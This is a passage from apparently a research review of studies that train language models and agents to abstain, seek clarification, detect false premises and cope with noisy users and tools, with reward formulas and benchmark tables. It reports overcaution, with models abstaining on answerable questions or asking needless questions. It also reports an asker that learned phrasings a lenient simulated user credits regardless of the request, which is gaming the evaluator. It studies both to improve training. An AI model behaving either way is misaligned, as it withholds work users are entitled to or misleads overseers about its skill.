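Liang and colleagues provide better evidence that learning to abstain on maths changes behaviour elsewhere. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT on 4,600 examples from 12 datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, ethics and reading comprehension. They then trained it with RL on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unsolvable.

Their reward discourages needless abstention. On a solvable problem, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unsolvable one, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that the explanation matches a reference. Even if the model expects the full reward for its explanation, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the model thinks the problem is more than 50% likely to be unsolvable. Under the reward used by Shi and colleagues, a much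 lower probability was enough when the problem was hard. The trained model abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions with the −1 penalty and 36.2% without it.

The main test, Abstain-Test, comes from the same 12 datasets plus SUM, so the finished model had been trained on every category in it. A version that skipped the SFT stage and trained only on SUM is a more useful comparison. The table shows percentages for several versions.

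| Version | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Also explains the flaw correctly | Abstains on answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 44.4 | 23.2 | 50.4 |
| RL on SUM only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 53.3 |
| SFT only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| Both stages | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
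| Without unanswerable training data | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 67.5 |

Training only on SUM raised abstention on the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test from 9.4% to 65.1%. The scores Liang and colleagues give for each subject imply that about a third of these questions are maths. Even if the model abstained on all of those, it must have abstained on at least about 48% of the others, compared with about 11% before training, so the increase extended beyond maths. By the same reasoning, it abstained on at most about 19% of the answerable questions outside maths. It therefore distinguished to some extent between answerable and unanswerable questions in other subjects, which a habit of abstaining on everything unfamiliar would not explain.

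However, the model correctly explained the flaw in only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions. The verifier was very strict, so the model seldom earned the reward for explaining. It seems to have learned to notice that a question was suspect but not to say why, which an agent would need to know to repair the flaw.

Putting examples in the prompt made the model abstain nearly as often as training did. Liang and colleagues gave the untrained model five worked examples from the RL training data, one of them unanswerable, and it abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. So the model could already recognise many of these questions before training. RL may mostly have made it more likely to abstain when it recognised one, which would help explain why abstention carried over so easily from maths to other subjects.

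The last row of the table shows that learning to abstain reduced the gain in accuracy on answerable questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on these questions, since accuracy rose from 48.8% in the untrained model to 57.2%. But a version trained only on answerable questions reached 67.5%, about ten points higher.

They also tested the finished model on two benchmarks that were not in the training data. On SelfAware, abstention rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the model had already been trained on this kind of question, because the SFT stage included another collection of questions with unknown answers. The other benchmark, Abstain-QA, has three parts and uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge.

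| Part of Abstain-QA | Abstains on unanswerable questions, before → after | Abstains on answerable questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook subjects (MMLU) | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |
| South Indian classical music | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% |

Only PopQA shows a large gain without a matching rise in abstention on answerable questions. The model became slightly more cautious about music overall and hardly changed on textbook subjects. Learning to abstain when premises are missing may therefore help little when a question looks complete but the model doesn't know the answer.

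### Abstention differs between categories

Liang and colleagues used 12 of the 20 datasets in AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), which groups unanswerable questions into six scenarios. Results vary widely by subject. The table compares DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from early 2025, with the 3-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Subject | DeepSeek-R1, unanswerable | Small model, unanswerable, before → after | Small model, answerable, before → after |
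|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 96% | 10% → 98% | 34% → 21% |
| Reading comprehension | 77% | 2.5% → 76% | 23.5% → 29% |
| Biology | 59% | 20% → 82% | 34% → 25% |
| Maths | 55% | 6.4% → 68.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% |
| Fact-checking | 55% | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% |
| World knowledge | 38% | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39% |
| Medicine | 14% | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% |
| Ethics | 0% | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% |

In biology, the trained model abstained more often on unanswerable questions and less often on answerable ones, so it became better at telling them apart. In world knowledge, it abstained more often on both. A test with no answerable questions, like the one Shi and colleagues ran on SelfAware, would not reveal this difference.

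Some of AbstentionBench's scoring conflicts with what an agent should do. One fact-checking question asks whether an apple tree gives bananas or oranges. The untrained models answered "apple", which the benchmark counts as a failure because its scoring requires the model to abstain. MIRAGE would count this correction as a success. Training on AbstentionBench could therefore discourage models from correcting errors, which robustness to flawed guidance requires.

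In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing transfer between scenarios, although they set out to study how individual training examples influence a model. They chose 300 questions on which a model should abstain, mostly questions with no known answer or a false premise. For each of four open models, they estimated which of the 64,000 examples in a general SFT dataset most affected abstention on those questions. They then replaced the responses to 1,600 of these examples with generic statements of uncertainty and retrained the model from the same starting point. For comparison, they did the same with 1,600 random examples.

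On AbstentionBench, abstention rose most for questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, the two scenarios that had guided the choice of examples. It rose much less for subjective questions and for questions whose context lacked necessary information. For questions lacking context, the chosen examples often raised abstention less than random ones did. Every replacement response expressed much the same uncertainty, so if abstention were a single habit, it should have risen evenly across scenarios.

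A model may be able to recognise a question with an unknown answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world, from its topic. To notice that a passage lacks a necessary fact, the model has to read the passage and work out what the question needs. A model that learns to recognise unanswerable topics could easily fail to learn to notice missing facts.

Training the model to abstain more also led to some over-correction. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the examples that had most discouraged abstention, OLMo2-7B abstained on 63.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 46.9%, but the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. Rewriting random examples raised abstention only to 50.2%, but spread the gains more evenly across scenarios. The four scenarios they report do not include outdated information, the closest counterpart to the misaligned guides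 in MIRAGE.

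## Training models to question ambiguous requests and impossible commands

Unlike a maths problem with a missing number, which has no answer, an ambiguous request has several, and a model can give one without noticing the others. A command can also be clear but impossible, like an order to fetch a plate from a kitchen with no plates. Researchers have trained models to deal with both flaws, but mostly in separate fields. Work on ambiguity often uses questions about databases, while work on impossible commands uses robots and simulated buildings.

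### Why models guess

Models from 2026 still tend to guess what an ambiguous request means. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer ambiguous requests from a simulated user, who corrected wrong guesses. The prompt didn't mention ambiguity, and the models usually tried to answer straight away. On Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous questions about databases, each model averaged 0.89 wrong assumptions per conversation.

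Telling GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification when it detected ambiguity reduced this to 0.34. But the model then repeated about one question per conversation and asked many irrelevant ones. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no needless questions fell from 36.0% to 17.4%.

*Learning to Ask* attributes guessing by tool-using agents to next-token prediction, the basic training in which a model learns to continue text. A tool call has named slots, called arguments, and if a user asks for a flight without giving a date, the model may invent a plausible one to fill the slot. The paper's remedy is a prompt that tells the agent to question the user whenever an unclear instruction hinders it. This prompt worked better than existing methods on the paper's benchmark, so the models could already ask useful questions to some extent, and training has to teach them when to ask.

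### Listing every reading

A model can also avoid guessing by answering every reading of a request. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. One example request is for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model states each reading and writes a separate database query for it in SQL.

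They trained the model with RL. The reward compares the results of the model's queries with the results of the valid ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{valid answers found}}{\text{valid answers}} & \text{if the question is ambiguous (recall),} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{valid answers found}}{\text{answers given}} & \text{if it has one reading (precision).} \end{cases}$$

If a question has two valid readings and the model lists four, including both valid ones, it earns the full reward of 1, because the reward does not penalise extra readings on ambiguous questions. When a question has only one reading, a list of four earns at most 1/4. Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, so most of the training favoured longer lists.

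They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Ambrosia and then tested it on AmbiQT, another set of ambiguous database questions, without further training. The table compares this model with the same model after SFT on Ambrosia and with two untrained models prompted to give every reading. Full coverage is the percentage of questions for which a model found all the valid answers.

| Model | Ambrosia: recall | Ambrosia: full coverage | AmbiQT: recall | AmbiQT: precision | AmbiQT: full coverage |
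|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 22.5 | 3.8 | 20.5 | 27.2 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.5 | 58.8 | 32.9 | 51.4 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 82.4 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 58.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 46.2 | 18.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 | 38.2 |

RL generalized to AmbiQT much better than SFT did. After SFT, the model found every answer for more than half of the Ambrosia questions, but on AmbiQT it did so no more often than before training. Saparina and Lapata suggest that the model had learned the structure of Ambrosia's databases and its common query templates.

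However, the test changed the databases more than the kind of flaw. Saparina and Lapata themselves explain that the model can generalise because "both datasets share vague ambiguity types". Ambrosia has three types:

| Type | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "What activities does each gym offer?" | Activities that all the gyms share, or a list for each gym |
| Attachment | Horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget | The budget applies to both genres, or only to thrillers |
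| Vagueness | The experience a job requires | The minimum years, or the preferred years |

AmbiQT's four types of ambiguity all resemble vagueness, the last of Ambrosia's three types, so the model had already practised a similar flaw on Ambrosia. For example, a request for students' ids in AmbiQT is ambiguous because the database has both an admission number and a roll number for each student. Training only on Ambrosia's scope and attachment ambiguities, then testing on AmbiQT, would come much closer to testing the model on a kind of flaw it hadn't seen.

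Part of the gain also came from writing better SQL. Qwen3-4B found the right answer to 22.0% of Ambrosia's unambiguous questions before RL and 88.7% after. The comparison did not include a clean-tuned control, meaning a model trained only on unambiguous questions.

We can still roughly separate the two effects using the scores. If every AmbiQT question has exactly two valid queries, the untrained model found at least one for about 32% of questions, and it found both for 29% of those. The figures were 57% and 16% after SFT, and 85% and 58% after RL. So SFT seems to have taught the model to write SQL but made it less likely to look for a second reading. RL seems to have improved its SQL and made it more likely to look for a second reading.

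The model also treated some clear questions as ambiguous, a habit that RL either taught or failed to remove. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, RL raised recall on ambiguous questions from 62.3% to 78.1%. But precision on questions with one reading stayed at about 41%, compared with 71% after SFT, so the RL model typically gave more than one answer to questions that had only one. It also answered "Unknown" more often than necessary, after training on some examples with that answer. A person can quickly dismiss an extra reading, but an agent that has to act must still choose one.

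### Rewarding useful questions

In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions. They divided the work between an asker, which talks to a simulated user, and a solver, which reads the conversation and writes the SQL. They trained only the asker, Qwen3-8B, and kept the solver fixed, so any rise in success must come from the conversation and not from the solver getting better at writing SQL.

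Their example is a request to "list the top earners", which leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings. For each conversation, precision $p$ is the share of questions that uncover a new ambiguity, and recall $r$ is the share of the ambiguities that the asker uncovers. The reward is their harmonic mean, called the F1 score:

$$R = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

Suppose the asker asks how many people to list, repeats the question, and then asks about earnings. Two of its three questions were useful and it uncovered both ambiguities, so $p = 2/3$, $r = 1$ and the reward is 0.8. Stopping after the first question would give $p = 1$, $r = 1/2$ and a reward of about 0.67. The rewards for asking, conditioning or abstaining on maths problems ranked types of response, but this reward also falls with each useless question. When a request has no ambiguity, the asker gets 1 for asking nothing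 and 0 for asking anything.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained the asker on 537 requests from the AmbiTab-Bird collection, then tested it on separate requests from that collection and on five other collections. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Collection | What the request leaves open | Task success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | Terms with alternative readings | 59.5 → 71.9 | 31.0 → 37.0 | 67.7 → 83.4 |
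| EW-Bird | Background knowledge | 69.0 → 72.2 | 33.6 → 38.0 | 69.8 → 79.3 |
| BIRD-Interact | Various annotated ambiguities | 9.7 → 9.7 | 32.1 → 36.4 | 57.7 → 65.1 |
| Ambrosia | Scope, attachment or vague terms | 35.0 → 37.3 | 24.0 → 27.3 | 71.7 → 81.8 |
| AmbiQT | Which of two similar columns to use | 56.3 → 59.4 | 19.5 → 21.7 | 58.3 → 65.0 |
| TACO | A table or a value | 72.8 → 77.0 | 29.1 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 89.8 |

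Precision and recall rose on every collection, but task success improved much less outside AmbiTab-Bird. On BIRD-Interact, success did not change because the solver could rarely write the complex SQL, even with the clarifications. The results come from a single training run, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues held out whole collections of requests from training, but they did not hold out any type of ambiguity. EW-Bird comes closest to testing a new kind of flaw, because its requests lack a fact that the solver needs, whereas the training requests contained terms that could be read in several ways. But both collections come from BIRD, an older set of database questions, and the researchers treat both as similar to the training data. Ambrosia's scope and attachment questions may also have been new to the asker, but the scores combine them with the vague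 ones. The results are good evidence that asking for clarification transfers to new databases, but weaker evidence that it transfers to new kinds of flaws.

Even after training, about two-thirds of the asker's questions uncovered nothing new, partly because its prompt instructed it to work through a checklist of every term that might be ambiguous. With a plainer prompt to ask only about unclear parts of the request, the untrained asker averaged 65.9% precision and 61.3% recall across the six collections, compared with 31.8% and 77.4% for the trained asker with the checklist. The two tests used slightly different sets of requests, but the prompt clearly affected precision far more than training did.

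The tests also omitted the conversation when a request was unambiguous, so they don't show whether the model trained to ask questions would question sound requests unnecessarily. A model could raise its recall on almost any collection by asking more thorough questions, and the drawback would appear mainly on requests that needed none.

The simulated user can also make transfer appear where there is none. To test for this, Ghoroghchian and colleagues showed the asker a request about a different database, then scored its questions against the original request. The untrained asker still received credit for 13.1% of the ambiguities in AmbiQT when a program with stored replies played the user, and for 70.9% when Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, did. Most of the credit in the second case could only have come from the simulated user being too lenient.

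Training raised this undeserved credit from Gemma by another 11.0 points on AmbiQT, compared with 3.7 points when the replies were stored. The asker had apparently learned phrasings that Gemma accepts regardless of the request. The results in the table above mostly avoid this problem because they use stored replies. If a language model played the user in a test of transfer, such phrasings could look like a general skill.

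### Searching before reporting that something is absent

An agent can often find an ambiguity by reading the request and the list of database columns, but it may have to move around to find a false premise. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an agent that moves through photographed 3D buildings. Each instruction names an object and the room that should contain it. If the object is not there, the agent must report NOT-FOUND, but only after searching the room.

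The researchers started with existing instructions that were possible to follow. A language model replaced the object in each one with something plausible that the room did not contain, and left the rest unchanged. A vision model then checked every view of the room for the new object. When the researchers inspected 5% of the pairs, they found errors in fewer than 2%.

The sound and flawed versions share the same building, starting point and room. There are 2,362 such pairs for training and 718 in buildings the agent has not seen. Because each pair has one sound version, an agent that always reports NOT-FOUND will be wrong on half of the tasks.

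The main score also penalises agents that give up too soon or wander. If the agent fails to reach the room or makes the wrong decision, it scores 0. Otherwise its score is

$$C \times \min\left(\frac{p}{\ell}, \frac{\ell}{p}\right),$$

where $C$ is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, $p$ is the length of its search, and $\ell$ is the length of a reference search. Searching for half or twice the reference length therefore halves the score.

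Su and colleagues added a NOT-FOUND output to DUET, a navigation model trained by imitating example routes. The model tended to give this output too early. Many routes through a room are reasonable, and the examples don't show when a search is complete. They then built ROAM, which uses a trained model to reach the room and a prompted language model to direct the search inside it.

| Agent | Reaches the room | Reaches it and decides correctly | Correct decisions among those that reach it | Search length | Main score |
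|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 7.8 | 4.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 9.9 | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 22.0 | 5.6% |

The fourth column is the third divided by the second. Once in the right room, all three agents decided correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half for always giving the same answer. ROAM's advantage in correct decisions therefore came mostly from reaching the right room more often. The language models are old, so newer ones might search better.

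ROAM also reported some objects missing when they were present. With GPT-3.5, 55.7% of these errors happened because the agent had not reached the right room, and another 31.0% because it failed to recognise what it saw. An agent in the wrong room may be correct that there is no plate there. An agent that learns to check a premise before acting on it therefore also needs the skill to look in the right place.

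The test used new buildings, but the flaw was always an absent object, as in training. Su and colleagues argue that several other false premises lead to the same decision. For example, if the plate is in the lounge, it is absent from the kitchen, and if the user gets its colour wrong, no plate matches the description. They expect instructions that are underspecified or fit several objects to need clarification instead.

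### Robots that carry on regardless

Current robot models often ignore false premises. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written command into robot arm movements. They wrote 1,413 impossible versions of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and paired each with the original task. The table shows how often the eight models, on average, completed the original task when the command was valid and when it was impossible.

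| Conflict | What is wrong with the command | Valid command | Impossible command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | It contradicts itself | 90.5% | 69.9% |
| Grounding | It refers to something that is not in the scene | 89.8% | 64.3% |
| Spatial | It assumes a false relation between objects | 89.7% | 51.0% |
| Physical | It asks for something the objects cannot do | 91.6% | 46.6% |

Many of the robots with lower scores in the last column had apparently attempted the original task and failed, rather than refused. When a model completed the valid task but not the impossible version, Hou and colleagues found that its first 20 movements were usually close to those it made in the valid task, with average similarity between 65% and 85% depending on the model. An experimenter who counted every failure as a refusal would therefore mistake clumsiness caused by training for caution.

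Telling the models to check the premises first didn't reliably help. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the command was impossible, but also 38.8 points less often when it was valid. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these models generally without making them more selective.

Self-contradictory commands changed behaviour least, which is odd because the contradiction is entirely in the words. One explanation is that some robot models barely use the words. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the picture was usually enough to determine the task. A model that relies on the picture can't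 detect a contradiction in the command, so training on flawed commands would first have to make it use the words.

Hou and colleagues cite *Do What?* (2025), in which Hsieh and colleagues trained a robot's model to detect false premises in instructions and give a clarification or correction before acting. When a robot responds in words, people can tell an objection from a failed attempt, which they can't do reliably from the movements of its arm.

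### What this predicts for transfer

Ambiguity and false premises are studied in separate fields, but they may have more in common than that suggests. Suppose a recipe tells the cooking agent to use the red pan. The agent has to find out how many pans in the kitchen are red, and the instruction is flawed unless there is exactly one.

| Red pans in the kitchen | What the agent must find out | What it should do |
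|---|---|---|
| None | That no pan in the kitchen is red | Report this, or use another suitable pan |
| One | That there is a red pan and no other | Use it |
| Two | That there is a second red pan | Ask which one, if it matters |

An agent that learned to count the objects matching a request could handle both impossible commands, which have no match, and ambiguous requests, which have several. Training on one flaw should therefore help somewhat with the other. But an agent trained on absent objects can stop searching as soon as it finds one match, as ROAM does, and would then miss a second match that makes the request ambiguous. Agents in DiscoBench also seem to have overlooked ambiguities by stopping at the first match.

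An agent trained on ambiguous requests should learn to keep searching after the first match, which also helps it establish that something is absent. It may still fail to report the absence. Every Ambrosia question that Saparina and Lapata used for training had at least one valid query, so the database model had no incentive to learn that a question might have none. Searching may therefore transfer better from ambiguity to absence than the other way round, but each new response, such as asking or reporting, needs its own training or a clear prompt.

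A model trained on databases has the list of columns in its prompt and never has to search a room. If it fails to notice that an object is missing from a building, the cause may be poor navigation rather than a failure to question the instruction. A fairer first test would ask about a database column that does not exist.

None of these studies trained a model on ambiguity and tested it on false premises, or the reverse. Such a test could start with the instruction pairs in VLN-NF. Researchers could add a third version of each instruction that fits two objects in the room, train an agent on the first two versions, and test it on the third. Every agent, including the clean-tuned control, would need to be able to ask a question as well as report NOT-FOUND. A programming version of the test would take less work, because Larbi and colleagues already have incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory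 descriptions of the same problems. Researchers could train a model on two of these types and test it on the third. The scoring would need to give credit for good questions as well as working code.

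## Training agents with unclear or inconsistent users

In a single customer-service conversation, a customer might make a vague request and then change their mind, and the order system might return an error. The agent can usually still finish the task by asking again, checking the records or retrying the tool. Two studies from 2026 compared agents trained on difficult conversations like this with agents trained on easy ones. In both, a language model plays the customer, with a fixed goal and some private facts such as an order number.

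### Seven flaws in users and tools

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyAgent, an RL method that disturbs some of an agent's conversations during training. It uses three types of user flaw and four types of tool flaw.

| Source | Flaw | What the agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous | A request that leaves the customer's intent unclear |
| User | Inconsistent | Needs that change or conflict during the conversation |
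| User | Redundant | Irrelevant or unnecessary details |
| Tool | Failure | An error in place of a result |
| Tool | Incomplete | A result that breaks off early |
| Tool | Misleading | Incorrect or inconsistent information |
| Tool | Redundant | A result padded with unnecessary details |

The appendix adds an eighth flaw, an "out-of-scope" user, but doesn't describe it.

Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, creates the flaws. Before the conversation starts, it rewrites the simulated customer's behaviour without changing the customer's goal. During the conversation, it alters some tool results. The user flaws make the task specification harder to understand, and the tool flaws make the evidence an agent would use to check an instruction less reliable.

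### Mixing clean and noisy rollouts

For each task, NoisyAgent runs many rollouts in parallel. Clean rollouts have a clear customer and reliable tools, while noisy ones contain flaws. Training starts with only clean rollouts, and noisy ones never make up more than half.

Instead of comparing every rollout with the mean reward for the whole group, NoisyAgent scores clean and noisy rollouts separately:

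$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{clean}} = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \hat{A}_j^{\text{noise}} = \frac{r_j - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $r$ is a rollout's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards among rollouts of the same sort. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds in three of four clean rollouts and one of four noisy ones.

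| Rollout | Score if all eight share one mean | Score with separate means |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With one shared mean, the clean rollouts average +0.5 and the noisy ones −0.5. Training would then favour whatever the agent did in the clean rollouts, even though those went better mostly because they were easier. Separate means prevent this. They also give more weight to the rare success under noise, which is the behaviour the agent most needs to repeat. Chen and colleagues explain that separate means stop either kind of rollout from dominating and keep training stable.

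The amount of noise depends on how well the agent is coping. For each type of noise, the method computes

$$\Delta = \text{success rate in clean rollouts} - \text{success rate in noisy rollouts}.$$

When $\Delta$, the gap between success rates on clean and noisy rollouts, falls below 0.05, the method increases both the share of noisy rollouts and their difficulty, for example by disturbing tool results more often. An agent that succeeds in 60% of clean rollouts and 52% of noisy ones stays at the same noise level. The noise increases once its success rate on noisy rollouts reaches 56%, which narrows the gap to 4 points.

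This rule has a weakness when an agent rarely succeeds. An agent with 3% success in clean rollouts can't have a 5-point gap, so the noise would increase even if the agent had learned nothing about handling it. The smaller model in the study started with 1.75% success on travel booking.

### Results with and without noise

Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, for 100 steps. They compared NoisyAgent with a control trained only in clean conditions, using ordinary RL with GSPO, the algorithm NoisyAgent builds on.

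The clean tests came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, two benchmarks of customer-service work. The noisy tests were versions of the same benchmarks from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four attempts at each task.

| Domain | Noisy: untrained | Noisy: GSPO | Noisy: NoisyAgent | Clean: untrained | Clean: GSPO | Clean: NoisyAgent |
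|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 24.12 | 31.80 | 36.40 | 35.31 | 46.49 | 47.59 |
| Airline | 23.00 | 32.50 | 38.00 | 27.00 | 37.50 | 40.00 |
| Telecom | 21.05 | 34.43 | 38.38 | 22.59 | 39.04 | 40.79 |
| Delivery | 11.75 | 16.00 | 21.50 | 13.75 | 21.25 | 22.25 |
| In-store services | 8.50 | 15.00 | 16.25 | 15.50 | 23.00 | 24.00 |
| Travel booking | 0.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 4.50 | 5.00 |

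In the retail domain with noise, ordinary RL raised success from 24.12% to 31.80% and NoisyAgent added another 4.60 points, so more than half of the improvement came from ordinary RL. Without noise, NoisyAgent added 1.10 points, so roughly 3.5 points of its advantage were specific to noisy conversations. Across the six domains, NoisyAgent beat GSPO by an average of 3.8 points with noise and 1.3 without. For Qwen3-32B, the average advantages were 4.7 points with noise and 1.8 without.

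A difference of 4.6 points in one domain could be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. But NoisyAgent did better than GSPO in all six domains with both models, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Fu and colleagues asked whether clean training makes an agent more fragile. Clean training with GSPO raised Qwen3-8B's noisy scores in all six domains, but it raised the clean scores more, so the gap between the two widened in every domain. In retail, the gap grew from 11.2 to 14.7 points but stayed at about 32% of the clean score, so by that measure the agent was about as fragile as before. After NoisyAgent, the gap in retail was 24% of the clean score.

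Meituan, the Chinese company where several of the researchers work, had already used a similar method. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with instruction noise and tool noise. It reports substantial gains under noise and equal or slightly better results on standard tests.

### What the agent may have learned

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two separate orders while the order system sometimes produces errors. The untrained model checks the customer's identity, finds both items and gets confirmation. It then recommends desk lamps and discusses student discounts, but never processes the returns. The NoisyAgent model collects the same information and processes both returns. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the NoisyAgent model completed under noise.

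The model may have learned mainly to stay on task after a disturbance. That habit should help with many new flaws, as long as the right response is to carry on. It wouldn't help the agent notice that a tool has returned a plausible but false price. Also, the comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary RL might have taught the same habit.

NoisyAgent also changed how the model communicates. In noisy retail tasks, the model made 11.4 tool calls per conversation, compared with 13.7 after GSPO, but wrote nearly twice as much to the customer. It also wrote about twice as much in clean tasks, averaging 3,923 tokens (short pieces of text) against 1,982. Success rates don't measure how much the customer has to read, so they might not reveal mild over-correction, in which the agent explains and confirms things that were already clear.

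### Why the clean rollouts matter

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, training Qwen3-8B and testing it on delivery tasks.

| Training | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed noise difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise (GSPO) | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Untrained | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Putting noise in every rollout removed nearly all the benefit of training. The agent had barely learned the delivery tasks and did badly both with and without noise, whereas an over-correcting agent would have done badly only without it. Clean cases keep an agent from distrusting sound instructions, and this result suggests they also help it learn the task.

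A shortage of successful rollouts might explain this, since RL gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. But the benchmark's noise lowered the untrained model's success by only two points, so the shortage would have to come from harsher noise in training. Or noise might make the reward a poor guide to which actions were good. If one rollout happens to receive a false tool result and another doesn't, the difference in their rewards partly reflects luck, whereas clean rollouts allow a fairer comparison between actions.

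The experiment can't show that the clean rollouts alone made the difference, because without them the method can't calculate the gap that controls the noise level. The noise schedule must therefore have changed too, but Chen and colleagues don't explain how they set the noise in this version. They also didn't try intermediate shares, such as 80% noisy rollouts.

Clean cases may matter less in SFT, because the model doesn't have to succeed at a task to learn from it. Most of the models that Alajrami and colleagues trained on fully damaged instructions performed about as well as the controls trained on clean instructions. But a transfer experiment that used RL on flawed instructions alone could fail because the agent never learned the tasks, even if training on those flaws can make a model more robust to others.

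### How new the test flaws were

AgentNoiseBench covers five user flaws and five tool flaws. Wang, Chen and colleagues illustrate them with a customer who wants to know how many suitcases their reservation allows.

| Category in the test | Example | Closest flaw in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | The customer doesn't mention the reservation | Ambiguous user |
| Inconsistent instructions | The customer thinks the limit is either one or three | Inconsistent user |
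| Redundant information from the user | The customer asks the same question twice | Redundant user |
| Topic drift | The customer also asks about meals and aisle seats | Inconsistent user, in part |
| Boundary probing | The customer asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable | Possibly the out-of-scope user |
| Execution failures | The reservation system is unavailable | Tool failure |
| Incomplete responses | The record lacks the cabin class | Incomplete tool result |
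| Erroneous outputs | The record shows three bags in first class, not one in economy | Misleading tool result |
| Misleading signals | A note claims that passengers can often bring extra bags free | Misleading tool result |
| Redundant information from tools | The record includes debugging data | Redundant tool result |

Eight of the benchmark's ten categories have a clear counterpart in NoisyAgent's training, which is unsurprising because eight of the twelve people who wrote the paper also worked on the benchmark. The other two, topic drift and boundary probing, are missing from NoisyAgent's main list but are not clearly new. The training included customers whose needs change, which is close to topic drift. It also included an out-of-scope user, which the paper doesn't describe. That user may well have asked for things the agent couldn't provide, which would resemble boundary probing.

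Chen and colleagues give one noisy score per domain, so their results don't show how the model did with topic drift or boundary probing. These two categories would also have little influence on the total. In the benchmark's own results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail success fell from 79.5% without noise to 72.2% with boundary probing and 68.6% with topic drift, compared with 59.8% with ambiguous requests and 39.3% with tool failures. In the airline domain, each of the 16 models had the same score with boundary probing as without noise. Either boundary probing had no effect on any of them or the table repeats the scores without noise.

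The benchmark's noise may still have differed in wording and severity from the training noise, which Qwen2.5-72B generated. A strong language model generated the benchmark's noise using a prompt that the researchers optimised to make a capable reference agent fail while keeping the tasks solvable. The results therefore suggest that the trained model learned something more general than how to handle Qwen2.5-72B's phrasing.

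If the appendix to the NoisyAgent paper is right, some test tasks had probably appeared in training. The main text describes training in artificially generated environments, but the appendix states that the training tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), the other training study covered here, τ²-Bench has 74 retail tasks for training and 40 for testing. NoisyAgent's retail scores fit four attempts at each of 114 tasks, the two sets combined. The comparison with GSPO is still fair because GSPO had the same tasks, but the absolute scores may be too high.

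A leave-one-kind-out test would need only a small change to this experiment, such as training without inconsistent users and reporting the score on them separately. Each Qwen3-8B run took roughly three to five days on 32 GPUs, so leaving out each of the seven flaws in turn would take another three to five weeks on the same machines.

### Adding varied personas

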